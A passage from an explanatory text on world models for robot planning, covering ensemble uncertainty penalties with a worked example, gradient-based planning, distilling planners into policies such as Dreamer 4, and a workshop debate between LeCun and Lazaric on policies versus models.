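Yoshua Bengio recommends that models estimate their own uncertainty. *Panel Discussion*, a set of notes on a 2026 workshop, reports his warning that any optimiser will exploit a model that makes only single predictions. One common method is to train several models and subtract a penalty when their predictions differ. Suppose four models predict rewards of 6, 6, 7 and 5 for plan A, and 14, 2, 13 and 3 for plan B. Plan A averages 6 and plan B averages 8. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 5.3 for A and 2.5 for B, so the planner chooses A. Running four models takes four times the computation of running one. The penalty also discourages plans that are good but unfamiliar, and it doesn't correct mistakes that all four models share.

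Developers can also train the model for the way a planner will use it. If the model is a neural network, a planner can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the plan's score, then adjust all the actions at once. For the OP3, one such calculation shows which way to adjust each of the 600 numbers in a 30-step plan, whereas the cross-entropy method has to find this by sampling. But planners of this kind had performed worse than sampling, partly because the model is trained to predict the next state and then used to find actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) adds synthetic training data to close this gap. With this extra training, the planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on a range of simulated tasks, taking a tenth of the time at each decision.

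The last remedy is to plan during training instead. Byravan and colleagues trained a policy partly to imitate their planner's choices, and it then performed as well without the planner. LeCun proposed the same step in 2022 for skills that a machine uses often. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Dreamer 4, which learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of human players, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside that model. In the real game, the policy acted without searching and sometimes obtained diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in the right order. The policy runs quickly, but it needs further training for new goals, and that training can exploit the model's errors, as a planner can.

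LeCun and Alessandro Lazaric, a fellow panelist at the workshop, disagreed about whether to train policies or plan with a model. LeCun argued that a policy for every possible goal has to contain far more information than a world model. In a town with 1,000 junctions and four directions at each, a complete model needs 4,000 entries, one for where each turn leads. A policy that covers every pair of start and destination needs about a million. Lazaric replied that a planner will try actions that were not in the model's training data, so a compact model may still be wrong about where those actions lead.

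According to the notes, much of their disagreement depended on how many tasks the robot had to do. A policy for one task can be easier to learn than a full model of the world. A robot with many tasks in the same world can reuse its model for all of them, but for each new task it needs either enough time to plan or good proposals.
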